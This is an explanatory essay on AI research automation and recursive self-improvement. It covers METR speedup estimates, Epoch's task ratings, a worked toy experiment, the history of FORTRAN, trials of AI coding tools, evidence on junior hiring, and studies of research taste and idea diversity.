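# Recursive self-improvement in AI research: how researchers' work changes and whether research taste becomes the scarce skill

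## The AI research cycle and the claim that judgement will be the scarce part

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build their own successors, each generation better at that work than the last. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist who wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. This was speculation for decades, but it has become a practical question because the companies that build the most advanced AI systems now use those systems to do part of the work.

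The *Technical primer*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026, distinguishes "AI R&D automation" from recursive self-improvement. The first is the growing delegation of research and development (R&D) to AI, and the second is the end point, where the process needs no human intervention. Other writers often use "recursive self-improvement" for both. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, places the field in the "early-to-middle stages" of recursive self-improvement already, arguing that current models speed up the making of future ones. The strict usage is more helpful for asking what remains for people to do, because the loose one covers both a company whose staff make every important decision and a company with no staff.

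According to AISI, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments at AI companies. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

AI research is only partly automated, and people still decide its direction, but the effects are already large. The research organisation METR investigated how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimates that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the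 gain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### One small project, from idea to result

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the research work of an AI company into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. An invented project that goes through all six, though much smaller than any a leading company would take on, shows what "setting priorities" and "judging results" mean in practice.

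Suppose a researcher wants a small language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next, to get better at arithmetic. She has three ideas: collect more practice problems, train the model to write out its intermediate steps, or present the existing problems in order from easy to hard instead of shuffled. Her team can spare her 400 GPU-hours, which is enough to test one idea properly. A GPU is the kind of processor that does most of the calculation in modern AI, and a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. She chooses the ordering because nobody on the team has tried it and, if it works, applying it to every later model will take almost no extra work or computation.

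Next she has to design an experiment that bears on her question. She will train some models on the shuffled problems and others on the same problems sorted by difficulty, then test all of them on 1,000 new problems. Each model requires a training run, in which a program shows the model examples and, after each batch, adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its answers come out slightly closer to the right ones. These numbers start at random values, so results vary by chance, and she plans three runs of each kind. Each run uses 8 GPUs for 5 hours, or 40 GPU-hours, so all six take 240 GPU-hours.

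Then she writes a script that estimates how hard each problem is and sorts the collection. She also adapts the team's training program for the experiment and writes a test that marks the answers. She starts the six training runs and monitors them. One stalls overnight when a processor fails, and she restarts it from the last saved copy.

The shuffled models score 56, 57 and 58 per cent, and the sorted ones score 60, 61 and 62. The four-point gap between the averages is wider than the spread within either group, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Analyzing what the gap means is harder. Starting with easy problems may help a model learn. But the sorted models also saw the hardest problems last, just before a test of mostly hard problems, so they may have done well only because that material was fresh. Both explanations fit the six scores. With 160 GPU-hours left, enough for four more runs,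 she goes back to the design phase, which is why people speak of a research cycle.

When she is satisfied, she writes up the result for her colleagues and recommends for or against using sorted data on a much larger model, where a mistake would waste far more than 400 GPU-hours.

### How much of the cycle machines do

Most of the working hours in that project go to building and running, while choosing the idea might take an afternoon. The eight AI researchers and engineers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) described a similar split in their own work. They said high-level planning took relatively little dedicated time but was crucial to a project's success, while coding and monitoring runs took many hours.

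They also thought that writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring training runs would be easier to automate than setting research direction and interpreting results, because the latter two require deep reasoning in new situations. They disagreed about the detailed planning of experiments, which some saw as fairly formulaic. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation. The two most optimistic predicted that in that time agents would turn a plain-language description into working code and a finished experiment.

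AISI's description of late 2026 comes close to that optimistic forecast, a little over two years into the five years it covered. AI automated the tasks in about the order Owen's interviewees expected, but faster. In some projects, AI systems now also propose their own hypotheses, which the interviewees had considered out of reach for the period.

Tracking this more precisely requires a list of tasks. Economists who study automation usually rely on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations and what people in them do, but it is far too coarse for AI research. The first task it lists for computer and information research scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks, grouped under the six phases. It split a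 task wherever machines might plausibly take over the parts at very different times. In the "run" phase, for instance, it separated monitoring training runs from maintaining the hardware and from keeping the service that customers use stable.

Epoch rated how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. The right-hand column below shows what each level means for one job from the arithmetic project, the script that sorts problems by difficulty.

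| Rating | Division of work | The sorting script |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | AI adds nothing | The researcher writes it alone |
| 1 | AI is an occasional convenience, for looking things up or polishing | She asks a chatbot for the name of a function |
| 2 | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI completes lines as she types, and she reads each one |
| 3 | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | AI writes the parts; she chooses how to measure difficulty and fits the parts together |
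| 4 | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks for the problems in order of difficulty and checks what comes back |
| 5 | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent in charge of the experiment writes the script and uses it unasked |

AISI does not use this scale, but its account of late 2026 can be roughly mapped onto it. Writing experiment code looks like a 3 or a 4. Monitoring runs is probably close to that, since agents now carry out experiments and repair the infrastructure they run on. Deciding whether to scale up a method, meaning to spend heavily on applying to a large model what worked on a small one, looks like a 3 at most. At level 4 the machine leads and the person only supervises and approves, whereas in AISI's account people judge which results to pursue. Epoch treats this kind of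 decision in more detail because people disagree about how soon machines will make it well.

Epoch calls its ratings quite subjective and also acknowledges a deeper weakness, which is that the list describes how people do research. AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like a human workflow, and some tasks may disappear. For example, an agent that can pass its findings directly to other agents doesn't need to write a memo. A count of automated tasks could then miss the change it was meant to detect. Still, the list lets readers ask which part of the job any impressive result covers.

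Toner and colleagues divide the work more simply, drawing on a July 2025 workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. At most leading companies, two roles drive research. Research engineers write the code for experiments, fix bugs, make systems more efficient and assemble datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, choose among ideas and divide up the computing power. At the time of the workshop, AI was helping the engineers most. One researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company, who also chose what to hand over, described using AI to generate about a thousand practice environments for training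 future models, far more than he could have made alone.

The same authors divide the work into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation (proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them), and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark, or standard test, for the upper two. Full automation would require machines to master those two levels, but good data about them may not appear until shortly before that happens, so full automation may be hard to see coming.

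In the arithmetic project, the researcher needed judgement at both ends of the cycle, first to pick the idea and later to see that six clean scores did not settle her question. The ladder can obscure this because it suggests that judgement comes at the start and labour afterwards. "Analysis" includes both computing two averages, which any machine can do, and noticing the rival explanation, which is what Owen's interviewees meant when they called analysis hard.

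### Research taste and the two claims about people

Researchers use the term "research taste" for skill at picking problems worth solving, designing informative experiments and drawing the right conclusions from results. The word "taste" fits because no procedure can give the right answer to these choices in advance. A person with good taste is right more often than others, but may have trouble explaining how.

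Judgement has two parts. The first is problem choice, which means deciding what to work on. The researcher exercised it when she passed over two other reasonable ideas and spent her budget on studying the order of the data. If ordering turns out to be a dead end, the project will fail even with flawless code and careful analysis.

Experimental taste is the ability to choose the next experiment on a given problem and interpret its result. She could use her last four runs to repeat the original comparison, with two more of each kind. That would make her surer of the four-point gap but wouldn't help her choose between the two explanations. She would probably learn much more by using the same 160 GPU-hours to train models on shuffled data with only the hardest problems held back until the end. If these models score around 61 per cent, fresh memory of hard problems is enough to produce the gain,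 and the easy-to-hard ordering probably adds little. If they score around 57, the fresh-memory explanation is doubtful.

One recurring claim is that as machines take over building and running experiments, people must still tell them what to do. An agent can write the sorting script and watch the runs, but a person chose better arithmetic as the goal and decided what would count as better. The claim could mean only that people set a broad aim for a whole company, or it could mean that they must define the goal and the test for every project. AI systems that propose and test their own ideas already cast doubt on the more demanding version.

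The other claim is that research taste will be the scarce skill, meaning that it will be both much needed and hard to get more of. Few people can repair a mechanical typewriter, but that skill isn't scarce in this sense because hardly anyone needs it. Taste will be scarce only if research depends on it and neither training people nor improving machines can quickly produce much more of it. The claim could therefore be true for a few years and then stop being true.

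Whether taste becomes the scarce skill depends a good deal on how automation unfolds. Toner and colleagues describe four possibilities that workshop participants had in mind, often without realising that they differed. In the first, AI takes over a growing share of research, the gain in productivity climbs from perhaps 20 per cent to tenfold and then a hundredfold, and whatever was hard to automate is soon automated too, so taste would be scarce only briefly. In the second, automation spreads just as widely but yields too little to feed further improvement, and capabilities level off early. This leaves the question of taste open, since machines might do most of the choosing without getting much better at it. In the third, AI automates coding and experiments but cannot come up with whole new research programmes, so human work limits the pace of research, as the scarcity claim describes. In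 the fourth, people keep discovering that progress needs some new kind of contribution that machines cannot yet make. People would stay central, but the scarce skill might keep changing and need not be taste.

The evidence does not easily settle whether AI research is on course for fast progress or a plateau. People who expect fast progress think each newly automated task helps automate the next. People who expect a plateau reply that the tasks automated so far were unusually easy to describe and check, so success with them is weak evidence about the rest. The two sides disagree about whether research taste, such as choosing a problem or reading an ambiguous result, is more of the same kind of work or a different kind for which no one can write a good test.

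Toner and colleagues suggest some signs to watch for inside companies. If a company laid off junior research engineers while hiring research scientists, it would seem to expect AI to replace the engineers soon and the scientists later. More directly, they propose comparing how much computing power goes to experiments designed mainly by AI and how much goes to those designed mainly by people. Computing power is expensive and every team wants more of it, so the split would show how far a company's leaders trust AI's research taste.

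## What automated programming tools did to programmers' skills

In the 1950s, compilers automated part of programmers' work by translating instructions written in something close to mathematical notation into the elementary operations of a particular computer. People at the time called this "automatic programming". Some hoped it would make skilled programmers unnecessary, while others thought it would take over only the tedious work. AI coding tools have revived the debate, and there is now evidence from controlled trials and payroll records.

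### Compilers in the 1950s and 1960s

Before 1954, almost all programmers wrote in machine language, the numeric codes that the hardware executes, or in assembly language, which gives those codes short names. John Backus led the IBM team that built FORTRAN, the first widely used compiler. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalled that programmers saw their work as a creative art, and he agreed.

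Much of the skill in early programming was in working around the machine's limits. Many early computers had no built-in way to handle numbers of very different sizes, so programmers had to work out in advance how large each value might grow and keep it within a fixed range. Ensmenger (2003), in *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over*, also describes how programmers would place an instruction at the exact spot on a rotating memory drum that would be passing under the reading head when the computer needed it.

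Few programmers believed that a machine could do this kind of work. Earlier automatic systems had slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten, and promoters had exaggerated what the systems could do. Pride was another reason for the doubt, as Backus (1976) described many programmers of the period as a priesthood.

IBM had a commercial reason to try anyway. Backus estimated that a computer centre in 1954 spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and that programmers used between a quarter and a half of the computer's time for debugging. Programming and debugging could therefore make up three quarters of the cost of running the centre, and that share would rise as hardware got cheaper.

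Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) wrote in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* that they aimed to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of the previous effort. In one job they described, a programmer took a one-day course, consulted the manual and wrote the program in four hours, using 47 FORTRAN statements. The compiler turned these into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first output was wrong, so he studied it, found and corrected the faulty statement, and recompiled the program successfully. He thought that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. Backus and colleagues warned that one case chosen by a system's own makers is seldom a good measure of its usefulness.

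The compiler was also good at making programs run fast, the skill programmers were proudest of. According to Backus, the rearrangements it made often astonished his team, who would not have thought of them. IBM distributed FORTRAN in April 1957, and a year later over half of 26 surveyed computer centres used it for more than half of their problems. By the autumn of 1958 it produced more than half of the machine instructions for the roughly 66 computers of the model it was written for. Skill at placing instructions and managing a machine's few registers must have lost much of its value for ordinary scientific work within about two years.

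Planning a program became more valuable relative to coding it. In the late 1940s the computing pioneers Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann had divided programming into planning, which scientists did, and coding, which they treated as clerical work and which mostly fell to women. Ensmenger shows that the division never held in practice, because coders often had to go back to the mathematics to complete a program. Compilers removed much of the tedious work and left programmers more time for design and analysis, which raised their standing. One sign of this was that "programmer" replaced "coder", though Backus took a less flattering view of the change. In the *Transcript of Question and Answer Session*, he said it happened for the same reason that people now called janitors custodians.

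Willis Ware, an industry analyst whom Ensmenger quotes, estimated in 1965 that analysing and defining the problem took at least half of the working hours on a programming project. He argued that better languages would not shorten the thinking. A compiler could produce such a split by shortening only the coding. For example, if a project needs one day of planning and five days of coding, and a compiler cuts the coding to one day, planning rises from a sixth of the working time to half, even though it still takes one day.

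The number of programmers grew, though counts from the period are rough. Industry observers in 1967 put it at 100,000 or more in the United States and said that employers needed at least 50,000 more immediately. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Manpower Outlook* (1974) gives 176,000 for 1970 and reports that employment in all computer jobs more than quadrupled during the 1960s. *Enumerating full-time programmers* gives 180,000 for 1973, well below earlier reports, and advised colleges to consider whether so many programming courses were justified.

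The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected easier languages and ready-made programs to slow the growth in demand for programmers. It forecast that the number of programmers would grow by about 40 per cent over the 1970s, and the number of systems analysts, who work out what a program should do, by about 60 per cent. It expected the number of keypunch operators, who typed data onto cards, to fall from 300,000 to 235,000. The number of workers in computer occupations rose from 450,000 in 1970 to 4.6 million in 2014, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Occupations in Information Technology*, which defines these occupations differently.

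Compilers were only part of the reason for the growth, since computers also became far cheaper over the same decades and people found many new uses for them. But the growth shows that automating most of the coding need not reduce the number of people who program for a living. In this case it didn't, because customers wanted far more software as it became cheaper to make.

Employers in the 1960s had their own version of the belief in taste, which was that good programmers are born rather than made. They often cited an IBM study in which an excellent programmer's code was 26 times as efficient as an average colleague's. Ensmenger points out that the study had serious flaws and covered only twelve people. Programmers really were in short supply, but the evidence that a rare gift explained the shortage was poor.

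### Controlled trials of AI coding tools

The evidence that FORTRAN saved time is mainly recollections and selected cases. Researchers have tested AI coding tools in randomised trials, which randomly assign who may use the tool, or on which tasks, so that other differences between the groups tend to even out.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three trials of GitHub Copilot, which suggests completions for the code a programmer is typing. Microsoft introduced the tool in 2022, and Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*. Each company gave a random group of its developers access before the rest. Across the 4,867 developers, access raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent. The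 standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 46 per cent.

Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it, MIT Sloan reports. The companies designed and ran the experiments, and the economists analysed the data. Copilot in those years was roughly a 2 on Epoch's scale of automation, since it sped up typing while a person directed the work, so the trials tested an earlier kind of tool. Their measure of output was the number of finished tasks, which a developer can raise by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

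Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided that problem by settling the tasks before deciding which could be done with AI. The team, from METR, recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and help to improve. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most developers who used AI worked with Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

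The table converts the results into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Basis of the figure | Minutes with AI allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before starting | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after finishing | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers were slower with AI but believed they had been faster. The size of the effect is uncertain because so few people took part, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent more time. The developers judged fairly well which tasks would be long and which short, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed, in some cases even after weeks of practice. This is a good reason to be careful with any worker's estimate of their own speedup, including estimates from staff at AI companies.

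Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers expected too much from AI, and they knew their projects so well that it had little to add. The projects were large and complicated. The AI was unreliable, so developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how things were done in each project. The sample is too small to show how much each cause mattered. Several would be weaker or absent in a new or unfamiliar project, and Becker and colleagues said AI might well speed up work there.

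METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable and the estimates of time saved probably too low.

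Developers had come to depend on the tools, and more of them declined to take part in METR's study because they would have to do half of their tasks by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the refusals. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who joined held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

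If developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, a trial will understate how much time it saves. A hypothetical developer might have eight tasks that take two hours each by hand, on which AI saves 10 per cent, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but only two hours each with AI. AI would cut the total for all ten from 56 hours to about 18, a saving of two thirds. If she withholds the two long tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 10 per cent.

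The time spent on each task also became hard to measure, because a developer may work on one task while an agent runs on another. Some developers said the quality of their finished work, such as the amount of testing or documentation, differed depending on whether they had AI. Others took on different kinds of tasks.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the same data and finds speedups from 5 to 25 per cent depending on the context, compared with METR's overall estimate of 6 per cent. An overall estimate deliberately skewed towards high speedups, to explore the effect of the missing tasks and people, is 20 per cent. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards its own trial as very weak evidence of how much. Neither of its trials covers the agents of late 2026.

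In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because when work takes less effort, people do things they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who uses an agent to make ten charts that she would never have made by hand has produced them very fast, but perhaps to little benefit. METR describes surveys as flawed but useful, and their worst problem is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

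### Less writing, more specifying and reviewing

Becker and colleagues recorded developers' screens and labelled their activity at intervals of about ten seconds, comparing 74 usable recordings that totalled 84 hours. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They instead spent time writing requests to the AI, waiting for it (4 per cent of their time) and reviewing and cleaning up its output (9 per cent), and they were idle a little more often.

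Those developers mostly worked alongside the AI. Since then, people have begun to delegate larger tasks to it. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) covers the use of Codex, the company's coding agent. By May 2026, 81 per cent of sampled individual users had given it at least one task that would take a person more than half an hour, and 26 per cent had given it one that would take more than eight hours. A language model estimated these durations, and OpenAI sells Codex, so the figures are best read as showing the direction of change.

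By June 2026, the heaviest 1 per cent of users inside OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, spread over several agents at once. A person working an eight-hour day has about eight minutes for each hour of that work. Nobody can follow every step at that ratio, so the job becomes telling each agent clearly what to do and choosing which results to examine closely.

Agents also let people without programming skills do programming. At OpenAI, more than a quarter of what staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. Backus similarly wanted engineers and scientists to be able to use FORTRAN themselves. In both cases people needed less coding skill, but knowing what the program was for mattered as much as before.

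*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, collects evidence from company records. Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generates 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from just over a quarter in late 2024, and that engineers then approve it. At the payments company Stripe, agents produce more than 1,300 accepted changes a week with no human-written code. These figures are a poor guide to how much human work remains. By 1958, FORTRAN was generating over half of the machine instructions for the computers it ran on, yet demand for programmers kept rising for years.

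In most software firms, a developer packages a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reads and approves before it joins the shared code. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, a company that analyses how software teams work. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains.

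The comparison was not randomised, so the teams that use the most AI may differ from others in ways that also produce more bugs. Still, the result is what one would expect when code becomes faster to write but not to review. Someone has to review every generated change, and a reviewer who falls behind must either delay the work or approve it less carefully.

Surveys suggest that developers know the output needs checking. *IACDM* (2026), a proposal for more disciplined software development with AI, cites the programming site Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, in which 84 per cent of respondents had adopted AI tools but only 3 per cent highly trusted the output's accuracy. The share with a favourable view of the tools had dropped to 60 per cent, from over 70 per cent in the two previous years. People who use a tool daily without trusting it will spend part of their day reviewing its output.

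### Who gained and who lost

If the remaining work is specifying and judging, experience should become more valuable and beginners should find fewer openings. Employment records since 2022 show roughly this pattern, though economists disagree about how much of it AI has caused.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. Their main sample follows a fixed set of American firms, which together have between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They rank occupations by how much of the work language models could affect, and compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed two fifths with workers of the same age in the rest.

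Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same pace as in the rest. In the data to July 2025, this gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

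The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs did not rise. The declines are largest in occupations where people use AI mainly to do a task for them, and absent or unclear where they use it mainly to help them do the task themselves.

In the May 2026 revision of *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) use résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. Six quarters later, it had fallen by about 9 per cent at adopters relative to the others, while senior employment showed no break in its trend. The main cause was again slower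 hiring.

These results are compatible with the Copilot trials, in which less experienced developers gained the most. Suppose ten junior developers complete 100 small jobs a week and a tool raises each one's output by a quarter. Eight of them can now do the same 100 jobs. The firm will need fewer juniors unless it wants more jobs done, as software buyers did in the 1960s, or gives juniors work that seniors used to do. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign of senior tasks moving into junior job advertisements, but they did find that tasks AI can do were disappearing from adopting firms' junior advertisements.

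Rising interest rates could also explain part of the pattern. American rates began to rise in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a fall of about 18 percentage points for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes that number. But their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on office work. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested whether juniors at adopting firms respond differently to surprise changes in monetary policy and found no evidence that they do.

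Programmers also faced pressures unrelated to AI. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then pulled back, and a 2022 tax change stopped American companies from deducting software development costs immediately. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms and computer occupations to account for both, the gap for young workers remained. This is good evidence that the wider pattern does not depend on the technology industry, but little evidence about programmers, whom the test excluded. ADP Research found that by January 2024, when coding agents could do little unsupervised work, the United States already employed fewer software developers than six years earlier. AI's share of the decline is therefore harder to establish for programmers than for young office workers in general.

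Adjusting for education weakens the result more than any other adjustment. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the fall, from 18 points to about 9. This may mean that something else hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It may also mean that AI does best at what people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. The sample is also in doubt, because the ADP records for 2022 to 2024 show a gap of 13 points between the most and least exposed young workers, whereas a large government survey shows about 2, which could be due to chance. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

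The decline in junior hiring at adopting firms also seems too early for AI to have replaced those workers. It began in early 2023, when the tools could replace very little. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If those firms were too optimistic about AI, they may start hiring again.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice and from mentors. Employment of beginners has grown more slowly in jobs that depend more on codified knowledge. Employment of experienced workers has grown faster in jobs that depend more on tacit knowledge, even after adjusting for education. Research taste is tacit knowledge almost by definition, so this is modest support for the idea that it will hold its value for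 some time. But the study measures tacit knowledge crudely, using proxies such as required work experience, which employers can value for many other reasons.

### How far the precedent carries over to research

AI research overlaps a great deal with software development, and where it does, the automation of programming is a close precedent. A research engineer who speeds up a training program can time it before and after and check that the results are the same. Agents can take over such work much as they have taken over ordinary programming, leaving people to define the task and review the change.

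It is harder to tell whether the work is right in other parts of research than in programming. The FORTRAN programmer of 1957 saw at once that his output was wrong, and the developers in METR's trial sent their changes to projects with strict reviewers. The researcher in the arithmetic project had six clean scores and no error to find, but her explanation could still have been wrong without causing any test to fail.

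Paying customers provide a further check on software. When a program breaks, they complain or stop paying, and the firm finds out. The Faros data count such incidents. A mistaken belief about the best order for training data may only make later models slightly worse than they could have been, and nobody complains because they have no better model to compare them with. Research teams could therefore see the same rise in output as software teams without the rise in visible faults that would prompt them to review more carefully.

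Another reason programmers prospered after compilers arrived is that customers ordered more code once it became cheaper, and each new program needed someone to analyse the problem. An AI company may likewise want more experiments when code is cheap, but every experiment also uses computing power. The arithmetic project's six training runs would have needed 240 GPU-hours even if the scripts had cost nothing.

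The largest difference between compilers and AI systems is that compilers only translated procedures that programmers had written, while AI systems already propose and test some of their own research ideas. Programmers could move into analysis and stay there for decades because compilers could not choose problems or methods. Researchers who give up coding to concentrate on choosing problems may find that AI systems improve at that too.

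## Choosing which problem to work on

To choose a problem, a researcher lists candidates and estimates how much each would matter if it worked, how likely it is to work, and what it would cost. The researcher then commits to one. Few researchers write these estimates down. The table gives invented estimates for the three ideas in the arithmetic project and measures importance in points added to the model's test score.

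| Idea | Gain if it works | Chance it works | Expected gain | Weeks of her time | Expected gain per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect more problems | 6 points | 60% | 3.6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Write out intermediate steps | 10 points | 30% | 3.0 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Sort from easy to hard | 4 points | 40% | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 |

Collecting more problems has the highest expected gain, which is the gain multiplied by the chance of success, and sorting has the lowest. Dividing by the weeks of work reverses the order. Testing any of the three ideas takes all 400 GPU-hours, so she should choose by expected gain if the team is short of computing power and by gain per week if it is short of her time. Agents that collected data and wrote code in a day or two would make the last column matter less. Automating the later steps can therefore change which problem is worth choosing, even if a person still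 makes the choice.

The ranking also depends on guesses, because nobody can look up a project's chance of working. If sorting has a 20 per cent chance of working instead of 40, its gain per week falls to 0.8 and writing out the steps ranks first.

An agent can help draft the list of problems and estimate how much work each would take by trying part of it. It is much less clear whether agents can judge a problem's importance and chance of success, and according to AISI, people still set the priorities. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures only experimental taste because it gives every participant a fixed problem, so evidence on problem choice has to come from other tests.

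### Listing candidates

A model can produce dozens of research ideas in minutes, but they tend to be alike. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified a few earlier papers that had probably inspired each one. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the human and machine ideas by the kind of research gap each addressed.

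Only 12.1 per cent of the human ideas were "bridge" ideas, which start from the observation that two lines of work are separate and should be connected. For the models, the share ranged from 47 to 64 per cent. People changed one specific part of an existing method more often than the models did. About 9 per cent of human ideas replaced something, as in sorting the practice problems instead of shuffling them, compared with under 1 per cent of ideas from the two models that Chen and colleagues examined more closely.

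When Chen and colleagues let two models reason for longer, the difference grew in both, and the share of bridge ideas rose from 50 to 71 per cent in one. Asking several models may not help much either. Given the same earlier papers, two models from different companies produced ideas that resembled each other more than they resembled the human idea.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human ideas had all been published in selective venues, and the researchers behind them could draw on failed experiments and conversations with colleagues, while each model had one attempt and a few abstracts. The models were also told to look for gaps across the papers, which encourages ideas that connect them, though other wordings produced the same pattern. Still, a laboratory that lets a model draft its list of ideas should expect less variety than the list's length suggests. Each idea may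 look reasonable by itself, so the narrowness shows only when someone sorts many of them by type.

### Judging between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The proposals concern AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Much of this work deals with risks from future systems, so researchers often have no score to settle which project was better, and the test relies on human judgement.

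Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which pairs of fellows spend four months on a project. They had the model Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have prompted these proposals, then write new proposals to answer those questions. After several rounds of filtering, they had 45 questions with three proposals each. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, rated the proposals as if they were choosing projects for the next fellows. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

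Before the discussions, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, about as often as they would by chance. Afterwards, when a researcher was strongly confident in a preference, colleagues outside the discussion shared it 68 per cent of the time.

Talking may help because a short conversation can clear up misunderstandings and gaps in knowledge. In the recorded conversations, one researcher had misread the proposal in 17 per cent of the 129 disagreements, both found the text confusing in 6 per cent, and one did not know of relevant earlier work in 9 per cent. A conversation is less likely to settle a difference of opinion about how well a technique would work (23 per cent) or how to weigh importance, feasibility and novelty (21 per cent). Even after talking, agreement across all levels of confidence stayed near chance. Among strongly confident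 researchers it rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but each figure is based on fewer than 80 comparisons, so the rise could be luck.

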